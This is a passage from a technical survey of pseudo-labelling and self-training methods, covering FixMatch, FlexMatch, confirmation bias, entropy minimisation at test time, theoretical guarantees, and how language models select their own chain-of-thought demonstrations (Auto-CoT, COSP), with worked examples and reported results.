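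A student that only matched its teacher's soft labels would end up as a copy of it. Xie and colleagues therefore made the student's task harder by adding noise. The teacher labelled clean photographs, but the student had to reproduce the labels from distorted ones, with parts of its network switched off at random. In a smaller experiment with a teacher that was 84.0% accurate, the student reached 85.1% with noise and 84.3% without noise on the unlabelled photographs. With 1.3 million unlabelled photographs instead of 130 million, the student without noise did slightly worse than its teacher (83.2% against 83.3%).

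They had also tried methods like Lee's, in which the network being trained produces its own labels. These methods did less well on ImageNet in preliminary experiments, which they attributed to the network's low accuracy and high entropy early in training. A teacher that has finished training on the ground-truth labels is past that phase.

### FixMatch: confident labels and altered inputs

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, returned to a single network and hard labels, but took the label and the prediction from two versions of each image. The weak version is only shifted slightly and perhaps mirrored. The strong version has heavy distortions and a blanked-out patch. For $N$ unlabelled images the loss is

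$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\max_k p_k(\text{weak}(x_i)) \ge \tau\big]\,\big(-\ln p_{\tilde{y}_i}(\text{strong}(x_i))\big)$$

where $\tilde{y}_i$ is the most probable class for the weak version and $\tau = 0.95$.

The threshold removes the unreliable guesses that would otherwise push hardest. Used alone, it would also remove most of the learning, since a prediction of 0.95 or more on the same image leaves a push of at most 0.05. The strong version restores it. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.97 on the weak version and 0.55 on the strong one, the push is 0.45, in a direction that is probably right. The threshold also does the work of Lee's schedule. Few predictions pass it early in training, so the unlabelled images gain influence only as the network becomes more confident, and Sohn and colleagues found no need to raise their weight over time. (They attribute the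 threshold to Lee, but Lee's loss includes every unlabelled example, however uncertain the guess.)

With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, FixMatch had an error rate of 5.07%, while plain pseudo-labelling had 49.78%. Training on the 250 labels alone, with strong image augmentation, gave about 40%. Plain pseudo-labelling therefore did worse than using no pseudo-labels, but it was run without that augmentation.

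Sohn and colleagues also varied the threshold on one set of 250 labels:

| Threshold | Unlabelled images used at the end of training | Wrong labels among them | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.95 lowered the test error by about a quarter, and any value from 0.75 upwards worked nearly as well. The third column also shows that the network was somewhat overconfident. At a threshold of 0.99, a well-calibrated network would have at most 1% wrong labels, but this one had about 2%. When a threshold was in place, replacing the hard labels with sharpened ones made no significant difference, which makes sense because a label with 0.95 on one class is already almost hard.

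The alterations mattered far more than the threshold. When the network trained on weakly altered images instead of strongly altered ones, its accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to the 10% of random guessing, even though the loss still included the 250 ground-truth labels. The alterations also add knowledge that partly replaces labels, because somebody has to decide which changes leave the class intact. Sohn and colleagues mirrored the images in every data set except SVHN, which contains house numbers, presumably because a mirrored digit may no longer be the same digit.

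Pseudo-labelling cannot entirely replace labelled examples. With one label per class, accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 48.58% to 85.32%, depending largely on which ten images were labelled. With the same method and unlabelled images, labelling ten highly typical images gave a median accuracy of 78%, while labelling ten outliers gave 10%, which is no better than chance.

### FlexMatch: a threshold for each class

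A fixed threshold favours classes that are easy to learn. If the network is rarely 95% sure of a cat, it gets few pseudo-labelled cats and stays unsure of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, give each class $c$ its own threshold,

$$\tau_c = \frac{\beta_c}{2 - \beta_c}\,\tau, \qquad \beta_c = \frac{\sigma_c}{\max_j \sigma_j}$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the number of unlabelled examples that the network assigns to class $c$ with a confidence above $\tau = 0.95$. If 1,000 examples pass for the best-learned class and 500 for cats, then $\beta$ is 0.5 for cats and their threshold falls to 0.32. Early in training, when most examples have not yet passed, a further adjustment keeps $\beta$ low for all classes.

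On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, FlexMatch reduced the error from FixMatch's 46.42% to 39.94%. On SVHN it did worse: its error was 8.19% against FixMatch's 3.81% with 40 labels, and 6.72% against 1.96% with 1,000. The count $\sigma_c$ measures how well the network has learned a class only if all classes are about equally common. Some digits appear more often than others in SVHN's house numbers, so FlexMatch may treat a rare digit as a difficult one and accept poor labels for it.

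Sohn and colleagues had already found another way to help the neglected classes. They also used the ground-truth labels to estimate how common each class is, and adjusted the predictions to match those proportions. This lowered FixMatch's error on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels from 49.95% to 40.14%. (The baseline differs from the one above because the two papers used different alterations.)

### Do these methods still pay with a pretrained model?

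FixMatch and FlexMatch trained their networks from scratch. Most vision systems now start from a model that has already learned from millions of images, and fitting it to a new task takes far fewer labels. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, tested whether unlabelled examples still add anything. They used CLIP, which learned from images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. They adapted each with LoRA or AdaptFormer, two techniques that freeze the pretrained weights and train a small number of new ones. The six data sets were ones on which the frozen models do poorly, such as satellite images, eye scans and counting objects. Each had two settings for the number of labels, and the average accuracies over the twelve settings were:

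| Model and technique | Labels only | FixMatch | FlexMatch | Self-training on own labels | Self-training on pooled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LoRA | 55.7% | 53.7% | 56.2% | 54.7% | 60.5% |
| CLIP, AdaptFormer | 55.6% | 53.7% | 53.9% | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| DINOv2, LoRA | 56.0% | 47.6% | 48.6% | 52.9% | 61.2% |
| DINOv2, AdaptFormer | 51.6% | 47.7% | 47.8% | 52.5% | 61.5% |

FixMatch did worse than training on the labels alone in all four cases, and FlexMatch did worse in three. Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose each method's settings by ranking the candidates on seven measures computed from unlabelled images. On average, the chosen settings came within 2.6 points of the best available setting, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain all of the eight-point loss with DINOv2 and LoRA.

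The last column shows that the unlabelled images were still useful. Here both pretrained models, each adapted with both techniques, vote on the label of every image, and the share of votes for each class becomes a soft label. A fresh copy of the pretrained model then learns from all of these labels, with no threshold. The votes count equally because some models are much more certain than others, so their confidence scores are not comparable. Part of the improvement must come from combining CLIP with DINOv2, since pooling labels from only one pretrained model gave smaller gains, of 0.7 to 6.4 points over using the labelled images alone.

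Another comparison is much more favourable to the older methods. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation*, also freeze a pretrained model and train small additions to it. On CIFAR-100 with four labels per class, training on the labels alone gave 64.36% accuracy, plain pseudo-labelling 66.35%, FixMatch 77.31% and FlexMatch 79.39%. With 100 labels per class, the gain from FixMatch shrank from 13 points to less than 2. On Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes, plain pseudo-labelling with two labels per class reduced accuracy from 61.64% to 58.43%, while FixMatch raised it to 75.13%.

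The choice of data sets probably accounts for much of the disagreement. CIFAR-100 and Food-101 contain everyday photographs, which pretrained models already separate well, so the cluster assumption is likely to hold. The 2025 benchmark was designed to avoid such data, and its results vary widely. With DINOv2 and LoRA, FlexMatch raised accuracy on satellite images from 63.1% to 72.6% with two labels per class. It lowered accuracy on judging distances in driving scenes from 71.7% to 33.6% with ten labels per class. Scenes that look alike can differ in distance, so clusters based on appearance may predict the label poorly.

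Liu and colleagues (2026) treat pseudo-labels differently according to their confidence. Above 0.7, their method uses hard labels. Between 0.3 and 0.7, it uses soft labels from the weakly altered image, to avoid pushing uncertain predictions towards certainty. Below 0.3, it lowers the probability of the top guess. The method trains a separate small set of weights for each band. It reached 88.42% on Food-101 with two labels per class, against 87.73% for a single set of weights of the same total size, so most of the gain over using labels alone does not depend on having separate sets of weights.

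Other work applies pseudo-labelling in new settings. *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) uses FixMatch to label a large pool of images before choosing which to keep for training. In *Semi-Supervised Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026), the pseudo-labels are robot actions. Starting from a large pretrained control model, with 10% of the data labelled, the method achieved a success rate 8.0 points higher than the best supervised alternative. *Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the pretrained model's image-text associations to make its first guesses at the labels, then spreads those guesses across the unlabelled images. Its loss still includes a few ground-truth labels, but pretraining supplies much of the information that used to come from them.

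## How does a classifier come to believe its own mistakes?

Training a classifier on its own predictions can make it more confident in the wrong ones. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, define confirmation bias as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels that the network predicted. As its confidence in these errors grows, the network "will tend to resist new changes".

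Random label noise does less damage than a classifier's own errors. Suppose 300 photographs of dogs look much alike, and a careless annotator labels a random 30 of them "cat". A classifier that cannot tell the 30 from the other 270 learns to give "dog" a probability of 0.9, so it still classifies all 300 correctly. But a classifier's own errors depend on the input, as Chen and colleagues point out, so similar inputs tend to get the same wrong label, with few correct labels nearby to offset it.

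Poor calibration makes confirmation bias worse. But some wrong labels from a well-calibrated classifier also pass the threshold, and training on them can damage its calibration. In the extreme case the classifier collapses, but confirmation bias can also be limited to certain kinds of input.

### Two rounds on 1,000 photographs

To see how the errors build up, suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs and starts with 40 labelled photographs. Of the 20 taken outdoors, 19 show dogs and one shows a cat. Of the 20 taken indoors, 19 show cats and one shows a dog. If the classifier relies entirely on the background, it gives "dog" a probability of 19/20 = 0.95 for outdoor photographs and "cat" the same probability for indoor ones.

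The unlabelled pool has 300 outdoor scenes, 300 indoor scenes and 400 in between, such as patios and open doorways. The classifier has a confidence of 0.95 on the clear scenes, which corresponds to a score difference of $\ln 19 = 2.94$ between the two classes. If the in-between scenes get half that difference, their confidence is 0.81. A threshold of 0.9 therefore accepts the 600 clear scenes and rejects the rest. If 30 of the outdoor photographs show cats and 30 of the indoor ones show dogs, all 60 get the wrong label, twice as many as a well-calibrated classifier would produce at this confidence.

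The classifier now retrains on 320 outdoor photographs, 319 of them with the label "dog", so its confidence outdoors rises to 319/320 = 0.997. The score difference grows to $\ln 319 = 5.77$, and half of that gives the in-between scenes a confidence of 0.947. If the classifier is wrong about 80 of those 400, the two rounds compare as follows:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on clear scenes | 0.95 | 0.997 |
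| Confidence on in-between scenes | 0.81 | 0.947 |
| Pseudo-labels accepted | 600 | 1,000 |
| Wrong labels among them | 60 (10%) | 140 (14%) |

The classifier's predictions are the same in both rounds. It was wrong about all 140 photographs from the start, but after retraining its confidence on each is above the threshold. Of the 320 outdoor photographs it retrained on, only one, labelled cat, was evidence against predicting "dog".

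In *Combating Confirmation Bias*, Ding, Yin and colleagues (2023) counted such errors in the real task of matching entries for the same thing in a Chinese and an English database of facts. They trained on 30% of 15,000 known matches and used the rest to check the pseudo-labels. A simple threshold let in many wrong matches from the first round, and both correct and wrong matches then increased. Some errors could be detected without labels because the model had matched one entry to several others. A one-to-one rule removed all of these conflicts. To reduce the remaining errors, they kept only the matches on which several separately trained models agreed.

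### What reduces the bias

Arazo and colleagues tested two remedies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is similar but has a hundred classes. Their basic method first trains on only the labelled photographs for ten passes. It then gives every unlabelled photograph a soft pseudo-label, with no confidence threshold, and updates these labels after each pass using the network's latest predictions. Two extra terms in the loss favour low entropy and an even spread of predictions over the classes.

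One remedy is mixup, which blends two photographs and their labels in the same proportion $\delta$:

$$x = \delta x_p + (1-\delta)x_q, \qquad y = \delta y_p + (1-\delta)y_q$$

With $\delta = 0.7$, a cat image blended with a dog image has the label 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "dog". Predicting one class with complete certainty no longer fits such labels, so the network becomes less confident and better calibrated.

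The other remedy sets a minimum number of labelled photographs in each batch, the group of examples the network processes before updating its weights. With 500 labels on CIFAR-10, a batch of 100 would contain about one labelled photograph, and Arazo and colleagues raised this to 16. In the invented example, counting every labelled photograph ten times would limit the second-round confidence outdoors to 490/500 = 0.98. Confidence for the in-between scenes would reach only 0.875, which is below the threshold, so 80 of the 140 wrong labels would be kept out.

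The error rates on held-out photographs were:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 52.44% | 11.40% | 48.54% |
| With at least 16 labelled per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% | 46.60% |
| With mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% | 41.80% |
| With both | 13.68% | 6.90% | 38.78% |

With 500 labels, each remedy alone removed 17 to 20 points of error, and the two together removed 39. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, mixup accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The minimum number of labelled photographs per batch can also be too high. When it was 64, the error with 500 labels was 19.40%.

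A lower error rate could have other causes, so Arazo and colleagues also measured how certain the network's wrong predictions were. They used the average cross-entropy between an even distribution and those predictions, which is higher when the predictions are more certain. For two classes, it is 0.69 for a prediction of 0.5 and 0.5, 1.20 for 0.9 and 0.1, and 2.31 for 0.99 and 0.01. This measure rose sharply during basic training. Mixup reduced it, as did the minimum number of labelled photographs in the case with 500 labels.

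The evidence on soft labels is less clear. Arazo and colleagues report that soft labels did better than hard ones, but give no figures. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, found the opposite on gradually rotating digits, where hard labels gave 83.8% accuracy and soft labels 44.1%. The results probably differ because soft labels need sharpening, which the entropy term does in Arazo and colleagues' loss. Kumar and colleagues had no such term.

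How well the remedies work also depends on the network. With both remedies and 500 labels, a smaller network of a different design still had an error of 29.50%. It had fitted wrong pseudo-labels and had not learned the labelled photographs properly. Switching off random parts of the network during training and varying the colours of the photographs reduced the error to 10.94%.

### Fewer labels, more bias

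On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the basic method did better than training on the labels alone, which gave an error of 19.26%. With 500 labels it did worse, at 52.44% against 43.64%. (The comparison is rough, since the network trained on labels alone had more image augmentation and a different set of test photographs.)

Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, found that pseudo-labels become abruptly less accurate when there are very few true labels. They ran FlexMatch on two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. The final pseudo-labels were almost equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 labels per class, but much less accurate with 2. Final accuracy doesn't show how much of this drop comes from a bad start and how much from the reinforcement that follows, because fewer labels also produce worse first guesses.

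In another experiment, Wen and colleagues grouped the points into clusters, spread the known labels within each cluster, and added the resulting pseudo-labels to FlexMatch's own for five passes. The earlier in training they did this, the more it helped. On its own, FlexMatch corrected few of its errors after about 25 of the 200 training steps. For real photographs, they therefore build the first pseudo-labels from features that a network has learned without labels, and drop those pseudo-labels later so that they don't hold the classifier back.

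### Collapse and the balance term

A classifier can minimise entropy by collapsing to the same answer for every input, and labelled examples don't always prevent this. Arazo and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 500 ground-truth labels included in the loss. When they gave the entropy term a weight of 2 and the balance term a weight of 0.1, the error was 83.96%, close to the 90% of a network that always gives the same answer. Raising the balance term's weight to 2 reduced the error to 23.40%.

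A common form of the balance term compares the entropy of the average prediction with the average entropy of the predictions. Over $N$ unlabelled examples, training maximises

$$H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p(x_i)), \qquad \bar{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i)$$

If a two-class classifier assigns every input to the same class with certainty, the entropy of its average prediction and the average entropy of its predictions are both zero, so the difference between them is zero. If it gives every input 0.5 and 0.5, the difference is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0. The difference reaches its maximum of 0.693 when the classifier is certain about every input and assigns half of them to each class. Liang, Hu and Feng (2020) maximise this difference in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* to adapt a trained classifier to new kinds of image without labels, because it rules out collapse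 onto one class.

The term favours equally large classes, as *Deep clustering* (2018) notes. Suppose 90% of the photographs show cats. A perfect and fully certain classifier scores 0.325, whereas one that labels half the photographs as dogs can score 0.693, despite being wrong about at least 40% of them. Arazo and colleagues instead compare the average prediction with stated class proportions, which works for unequal classes if the proportions are known. Neither version identifies which class is which.

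Liang and colleagues address this by freezing the part of the network that turns features into classes, which was trained on ground-truth labels, and retraining only the part that computes the features. If the network gives an image a probability of 0.4 for a wrong class and 0.3 for the correct one, retraining may still push the wrong class's probability towards 1, so they add pseudo-labels based on the average features of each class.

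### Entropy minimisation with no labels at all

A classifier in use often meets images unlike those it trained on, such as photographs taken in fog. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, adapt the network at that point by minimising entropy on the test images, without any labels or training images. They change only the normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values in two steps:

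$$\bar{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad x' = \gamma \bar{x} + \beta$$

Tent takes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ from the current batch of test images, then adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which make up less than 1% of the weights, to lower the entropy. The other weights keep their values from training on labelled images. With a single image, the easiest way to lower the entropy would be to make the model certain of whichever class is already ahead. Tent makes this harder by using the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for a whole batch, but the model could still minimise the entropy by confidently giving every image in the batch the same label.

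On heavily corrupted versions of the CIFAR photographs, the errors were:

| Adaptation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| New $\mu$ and $\sigma$ only | 17.3% | 42.6% |
| Pseudo-labels | 15.7% | 41.2% |
| Tent | 14.3% | 37.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the new $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which are computed without using entropy. Minimising entropy contributed 3.0 of the 26.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.3 of the 29.9 on CIFAR-100. The network's initial accuracy also mattered. A network trained on house numbers had an error of 18.2% on handwritten digits, which Tent reduced to 8.2%. A network trained on handwritten digits had an error of 71.3% on house numbers, which Tent raised to 79.8%.

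Those tests were short. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) ran adaptation methods on sequences of 7.5 million images in which one corruption gradually changes into another. On the easiest sequences, an unadapted network classified 34.1% of images correctly, compared with 3.9% for Tent. Replacing only $\mu$ and $\sigma$ gave 42.6%. All but one of the published methods they tested, including some with built-in safeguards, eventually did worse than no adaptation.

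Their own remedy minimises entropy on selected images and restores the original weights every 1,000 steps, which brings back what the network learned from ground-truth labels. It reached 49.3% on the same sequences. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that accuracy drops sharply after every reset, and argues that a fixed interval is unlikely to suit every case. It also finds the long-run decline on images that differ from the training set in ways other than artificial corruption.

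In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) examined why entropy minimisation works at first and then fails. Wang and colleagues (2020) had reasoned that confident predictions are more often right, so greater confidence should help. To test this, Press and colleagues ran Tent only on noisy photographs that the network had initially misclassified. Accuracy on separate photographs still rose by 10.50 points, compared with 12.38 when they ran Tent on all the noisy photographs.

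The network represents each image as a list of numbers called an embedding. Entropy minimisation pulls the embeddings of the test images into tighter clusters. At first these clusters stay close to the training images of the corresponding classes, and many predictions improve. With more steps, the clusters drift away from the training images, and accuracy falls as the distance grows (correlation of −0.79). The clusters became tighter in both phases in more than 98% of cases, so tightness alone doesn't show whether adaptation is working.

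The drift doesn't explain why a network ends up with a single answer. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) traces this to an imbalance in the network's predictions before adaptation. An unadapted network classified 25.5% of foggy photographs as "geyser", presumably because the two look alike, when the true share was 0.2%. Entropy minimisation raised the figure to 99.3%. Another network, trained on tissue images from one hospital, classified 85.0% of a second hospital's images as normal, when the true share was 49.6%, and adaptation raised this to 100%. Severe imbalances like these grow, but a mild one can correct itself. On images from a third hospital, the same network started at 62.8% and moved to 52.4% after adaptation, close to the true 49.8%.

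Nielen and colleagues counter this by dividing each image's entropy by the share of images in its predicted class. If 85% of the predictions are in one of two classes and 15% in the other, both classes then contribute equally to the training signal. This prevented collapse in their experiments. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) instead leaves out images with high entropy to avoid the large gradients they can produce.

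### When self-training provably helps

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, prove that a new classifier can correct its pseudo-labels if wrongly labelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours. Two images count as neighbours if small alterations can turn them into the same image. For any sufficiently small group of images within a class, the neighbourhood must be at least $c$ times as large as the group. Let $\mu$ now stand for the proportion of images whose true class an allowed alteration could change. A classifier trained to match the pseudo-labels and to give altered images the same answer then satisfies

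$$\text{new error} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{pseudo-label error} \;+\; \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

The theorem requires that $c > 3$ and that fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in each class are wrong. With $c = 6$, $\mu = 0$ and 10% wrong pseudo-labels, the new error is at most 4%. At $c = 3$ the first factor is 1, so the bound does not guarantee any improvement.

In the invented example, suppose the alterations connect outdoor photographs only with one another. The outdoor cats, all wrongly labelled, then have no neighbours among the other cats, so $c = 1$ and the guarantee fails. Altering the backgrounds could connect the two groups of cats. But $c$ depends on the true classes, so unlabelled images alone are not enough to calculate it.

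Wei and colleagues also prove a version without pseudo-labels, in which the classifier only has to give consistent answers. This version requires every class to receive enough of the predictions, which rules out collapse in much the same way as the balance term. Even then, the classifier learns to separate the groups but not which label belongs to each.

Kumar and colleagues study inputs that change gradually. They assume that some linear classifier fits the data well at every step, that points of each class move by at most $\rho$ between steps, and that $\rho$ is smaller than the margin $1/R$ between the boundary and the data. If a perfect classifier exists at each step and unlabelled data are unlimited, their bound becomes

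$$L_{\text{new}} \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\rho R}\, L_{\text{old}}$$

where $L$ is a loss between 0 and 1 that is never smaller than the error. If points move by half the margin, the factor is 4. A loss of 1% could then grow to 4%, 16% and 64% in three steps, after which the bound says nothing. The exponential growth is not just an artefact of the proof, because Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the loss roughly doubles every two steps. Even when the inputs don't change at all, one round of self-training can double the loss.

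Self-training worked much better in their experiments than the bound suggests. They trained a network on digits rotated by at most 5 degrees and tested it on digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. It got 31.9% right with no adaptation, 33.0% after self-training directly on the strongly rotated digits, and 87.9% after self-training on each intermediate angle in turn. On school portraits, with labels from 1905 to 1935 and a test set from 1969 to 1973, the corresponding accuracies were 75.3%, 76.9% and 83.8%. The intermediate steps have to be small for each image, and accuracy was only 33.5% when the researchers instead mixed a growing share of strongly rotated digits into the upright ones.

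Chen and colleagues ask whether self-training can remove a classifier's reliance on a misleading feature, such as the background in the invented example. They assume that the feature is correlated with the label in the labelled data but unrelated to it in the unlabelled data, where it shifts each score up or down at random. When the score difference is 3, the entropy is 0.191 nats, and a random shift of 1 either way raises the average to 0.228, so entropy minimisation reduces the weight on the feature. When the score difference is 0, the same shift lowers the entropy from 0.693 to 0.582, so entropy minimisation increases the weight. The proof therefore requires well-separated classes and a starting classifier that is fairly accurate and does not rely too much on the misleading feature.

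Chen and colleagues also tested this on coloured digits. When each digit had its usual colour in 95% of the labelled data, the network started at 82% accuracy on digits with random colours, and entropy minimisation raised this to 91%. When each digit had its usual colour 97% of the time, the network started at 72%, and entropy minimisation lowered this to 67%. Measuring the starting accuracy requires ground-truth labels for the new data.

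## How does a language model choose its own examples without labels?

A pseudo-demonstration can help a language model or lead it to copy a flaw. In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Self-Adaptive Prompting*, Wan, Sun and colleagues (2023) give the example of Henry, who has 11 dollars, receives 18 more and spends 10. Without demonstrations, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights set up the calculation correctly but got 27 instead of 19. It answered 19 when the prompt included one of its own correct solutions to another problem. When the prompt instead included a faulty solution that kept halving its result until it reached zero, the model did the same with Henry's 19 dollars. When it included a correct solution that repeated its steps several times, the model only repeated that Henry had 11 dollars.

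People can avoid this problem by writing the demonstrations themselves, but that isn't always practical. Google Research's *Zero-shot adaptive prompting of large language models* notes that good example summaries of long articles and answers to medical questions are hard to write. A method that selects from the model's own answers needs a criterion it can measure without labels, such as how varied the questions are or how often the model gives the same answer.

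### Auto-CoT: one question from each cluster

Choosing demonstrations that resemble the question the model has to answer seems to help when their answers are right, but can hurt when the model has produced the answers itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, tested this on MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems. A version of GPT-3 solved the problems with the instruction "Let's think step by step", and these solutions served as demonstrations. With the eight most similar problems in the prompt, accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 86.2% for eight random ones. On two other data sets, where people had supplied the solutions, similar problems did better than random ones (48.0% against 47.6%, and 39.7% against 36.2%).

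Solutions to similar problems can lead the model to repeat a mistake. In one problem, a chef has to cook 15 potatoes, has already cooked 8, and needs 9 minutes for each, and the model has to work out how long the rest will take. The most similar problems were also about chefs and potatoes, and in each of them the model had calculated the time for all the potatoes instead of the remaining ones. With these solutions in the prompt, it made the same mistake and answered 135 minutes. With solutions to random problems, it correctly answered 63.

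Zhang and colleagues call this "misleading by similarity". Without demonstrations, GPT-3 got 128 of the 600 problems wrong. It still got 46.9% of these wrong with similar demonstrations, but only 25.8% with random ones. The errors were also concentrated among similar questions, as a classifier's errors are. When the researchers divided the problems into eight clusters of similar questions, the error rate was 52.3% in one cluster, compared with 21.3% overall. Eight demonstrations drawn from that cluster would include about four wrong answers on average, while eight drawn from the whole set would include fewer than two.

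Auto-CoT uses a small language model to turn every question into an embedding, groups the embeddings with k-means, and takes one question from each cluster. It starts with the question nearest the cluster's centre and moves outwards until it finds one with at most 60 tokens and a solution of at most five steps. These limits help because wrong solutions are often long, but Auto-CoT has no confidence score and never compares several answers to the same question.

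The errors are spread over more than one cluster, so more than one of the eight demonstrations can be wrong. If the clusters are equally large, taking one question from each gives the same expected number of errors as a random draw. Variety helps because the wrong demonstrations are less likely to share a mistake. With GPT-3, Auto-CoT averages 71.7% accuracy over ten reasoning tasks, compared with 70.6% for hand-written demonstrations and 63.8% for no demonstrations.

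However, *Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought* (2024) points out that varied demonstrations may be irrelevant to the question or show unusual ways of solving it. Its method repeatedly rewrites the reasoning in each demonstration, using the other demonstrations as examples.

### COSP: answers on which the model agrees with itself

Wan and colleagues add a measure of confidence. Their method, Consistency-based Self-adaptive Prompting (COSP), uses the agreement between sampled answers to choose demonstrations as well as to vote on the final answer. In the main experiments, which are transductive, it works as follows:

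1. Sample seven chains of thought for every test question, without demonstrations.
2. Find the majority answer to each question and discard the chains that lead to a different one.
3. Score the remaining chains and select five, each from a different question.
4. Put these five in front of each test question and sample seven more chains.
5. Take the most frequent answer among all 14 chains.

Step 2 also removes chains with visible defects, such as arithmetic solutions without numbers, solutions shorter than five tokens, and solutions that break up into more than ten fragments. It also removes chains in which the model writes new questions, because the model often goes on to answer those instead of the original one.

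The main part of the score is the normalised entropy of the answers. If a share $\tilde{p}_a$ of the $m$ chains for question $x$ ends in answer $a$, it is

$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln m}\sum_a \tilde{p}_a \ln \tilde{p}_a$$

(The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, but COSP selects the lowest scores and the text treats low entropy as a sign of a correct answer, so the minus sign must be intended.) Dividing by $\ln m$ makes the score 1 when all the answers differ. With $m = 7$ and votes of 5, 1 and 1, the sum gives $0.240 + 0.278 + 0.278 = 0.796$ nats. Dividing by $\ln 7 = 1.946$ gives 0.41. Other splits compare as follows:

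| Votes for each answer | Share of the majority answer | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100% | 0 |
| 6, 1 | 86% | 0.21 |
| 4, 3 | 57% | 0.35 |
| 5, 1, 1 | 71% | 0.41 |
| 3, 2, 2 | 43% | 0.55 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 14% | 1 |

This order differs from a ranking by share of votes. A 4–3 split scores better than a 5–1–1 split, even though fewer chains support its majority answer. This preference is questionable because three chains that agree on a rival answer are stronger evidence against the majority than two chains that each give a different answer. It probably has little effect in a large test set, where the model is likely to answer at least five questions unanimously.

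All unanimous questions have an entropy of zero, so COSP needs something else to choose between them. It penalises repetition, which had such a bad effect in Henry's case. It splits each chain at the punctuation marks into $Q$ phrases, computes an embedding $\phi$ for each phrase $q$, and averages the similarity of all the pairs:

$$R = \frac{2}{Q(Q-1)}\sum_{a<b} \cos\big(\phi(q_a), \phi(q_b)\big)$$

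With three phrases and similarities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, $R$ is 0.5. The score of a candidate is then

$$F = H + 0.2\,R$$

after both quantities have been standardised, so that 0 is the average of the pool and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Suppose a candidate has an entropy of −1.2 and a repetitiveness of 2. Its score is −0.8, and it loses to a candidate with an entropy of −1.0 and average repetitiveness. Entropy belongs to the question and is the same for all its chains, so repetitiveness alone decides which chain represents the question.

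The demonstrations should also differ from one another. Comparing every possible set would take too long, since 1,000 candidates can form more than eight trillion sets of five. COSP therefore selects greedily. It takes the candidate with the lowest $F$, then adds one at a time, each time minimising

$$F + 0.2 \times (\text{greatest similarity to a demonstration already selected})$$

Like Auto-CoT's clustering, this penalty favours varied examples, but COSP can still choose two similar questions if the model answers both much more consistently than the alternatives.

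Wan and colleagues set the weight of 0.2 according to how important they thought the terms were, without tuning it. Grandvalet and Bengio had used held-out labels to choose the weight of their entropy term, which limited the harm when the cluster assumption was false, but COSP has no such check.

In the final vote, answers from before and after the demonstrations count equally. Suppose the right answer got two of the first seven votes and a wrong one got three. If five of the next seven chains reach the right answer, it has seven votes in total and the wrong one has at most five.

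### How COSP compares with hand-written examples

The test covered four sets of arithmetic problems, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps. Every method sampled 14 chains per question and took a majority vote, so the differences don't come from extra voting. Both Auto-CoT and COSP used five pseudo-demonstrations, and the last column is for five demonstrations written by people. The average accuracies in these 2023 experiments were:

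| Model | No demonstrations | Auto-CoT | COSP | Five hand-written demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 62 billion weights | 55.9% | 49.6% | 66.3% | 66.4% |
| PaLM, 540 billion weights | 80.3% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-3 | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |

COSP did about as well as hand-written demonstrations on all three models, without labels. It outperformed prompting without demonstrations in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and data set. Its advantage over Auto-CoT was large for the two weaker models but only 0.4 points for the largest, so selecting demonstrations by agreement made little difference when the model was already good at the tasks.

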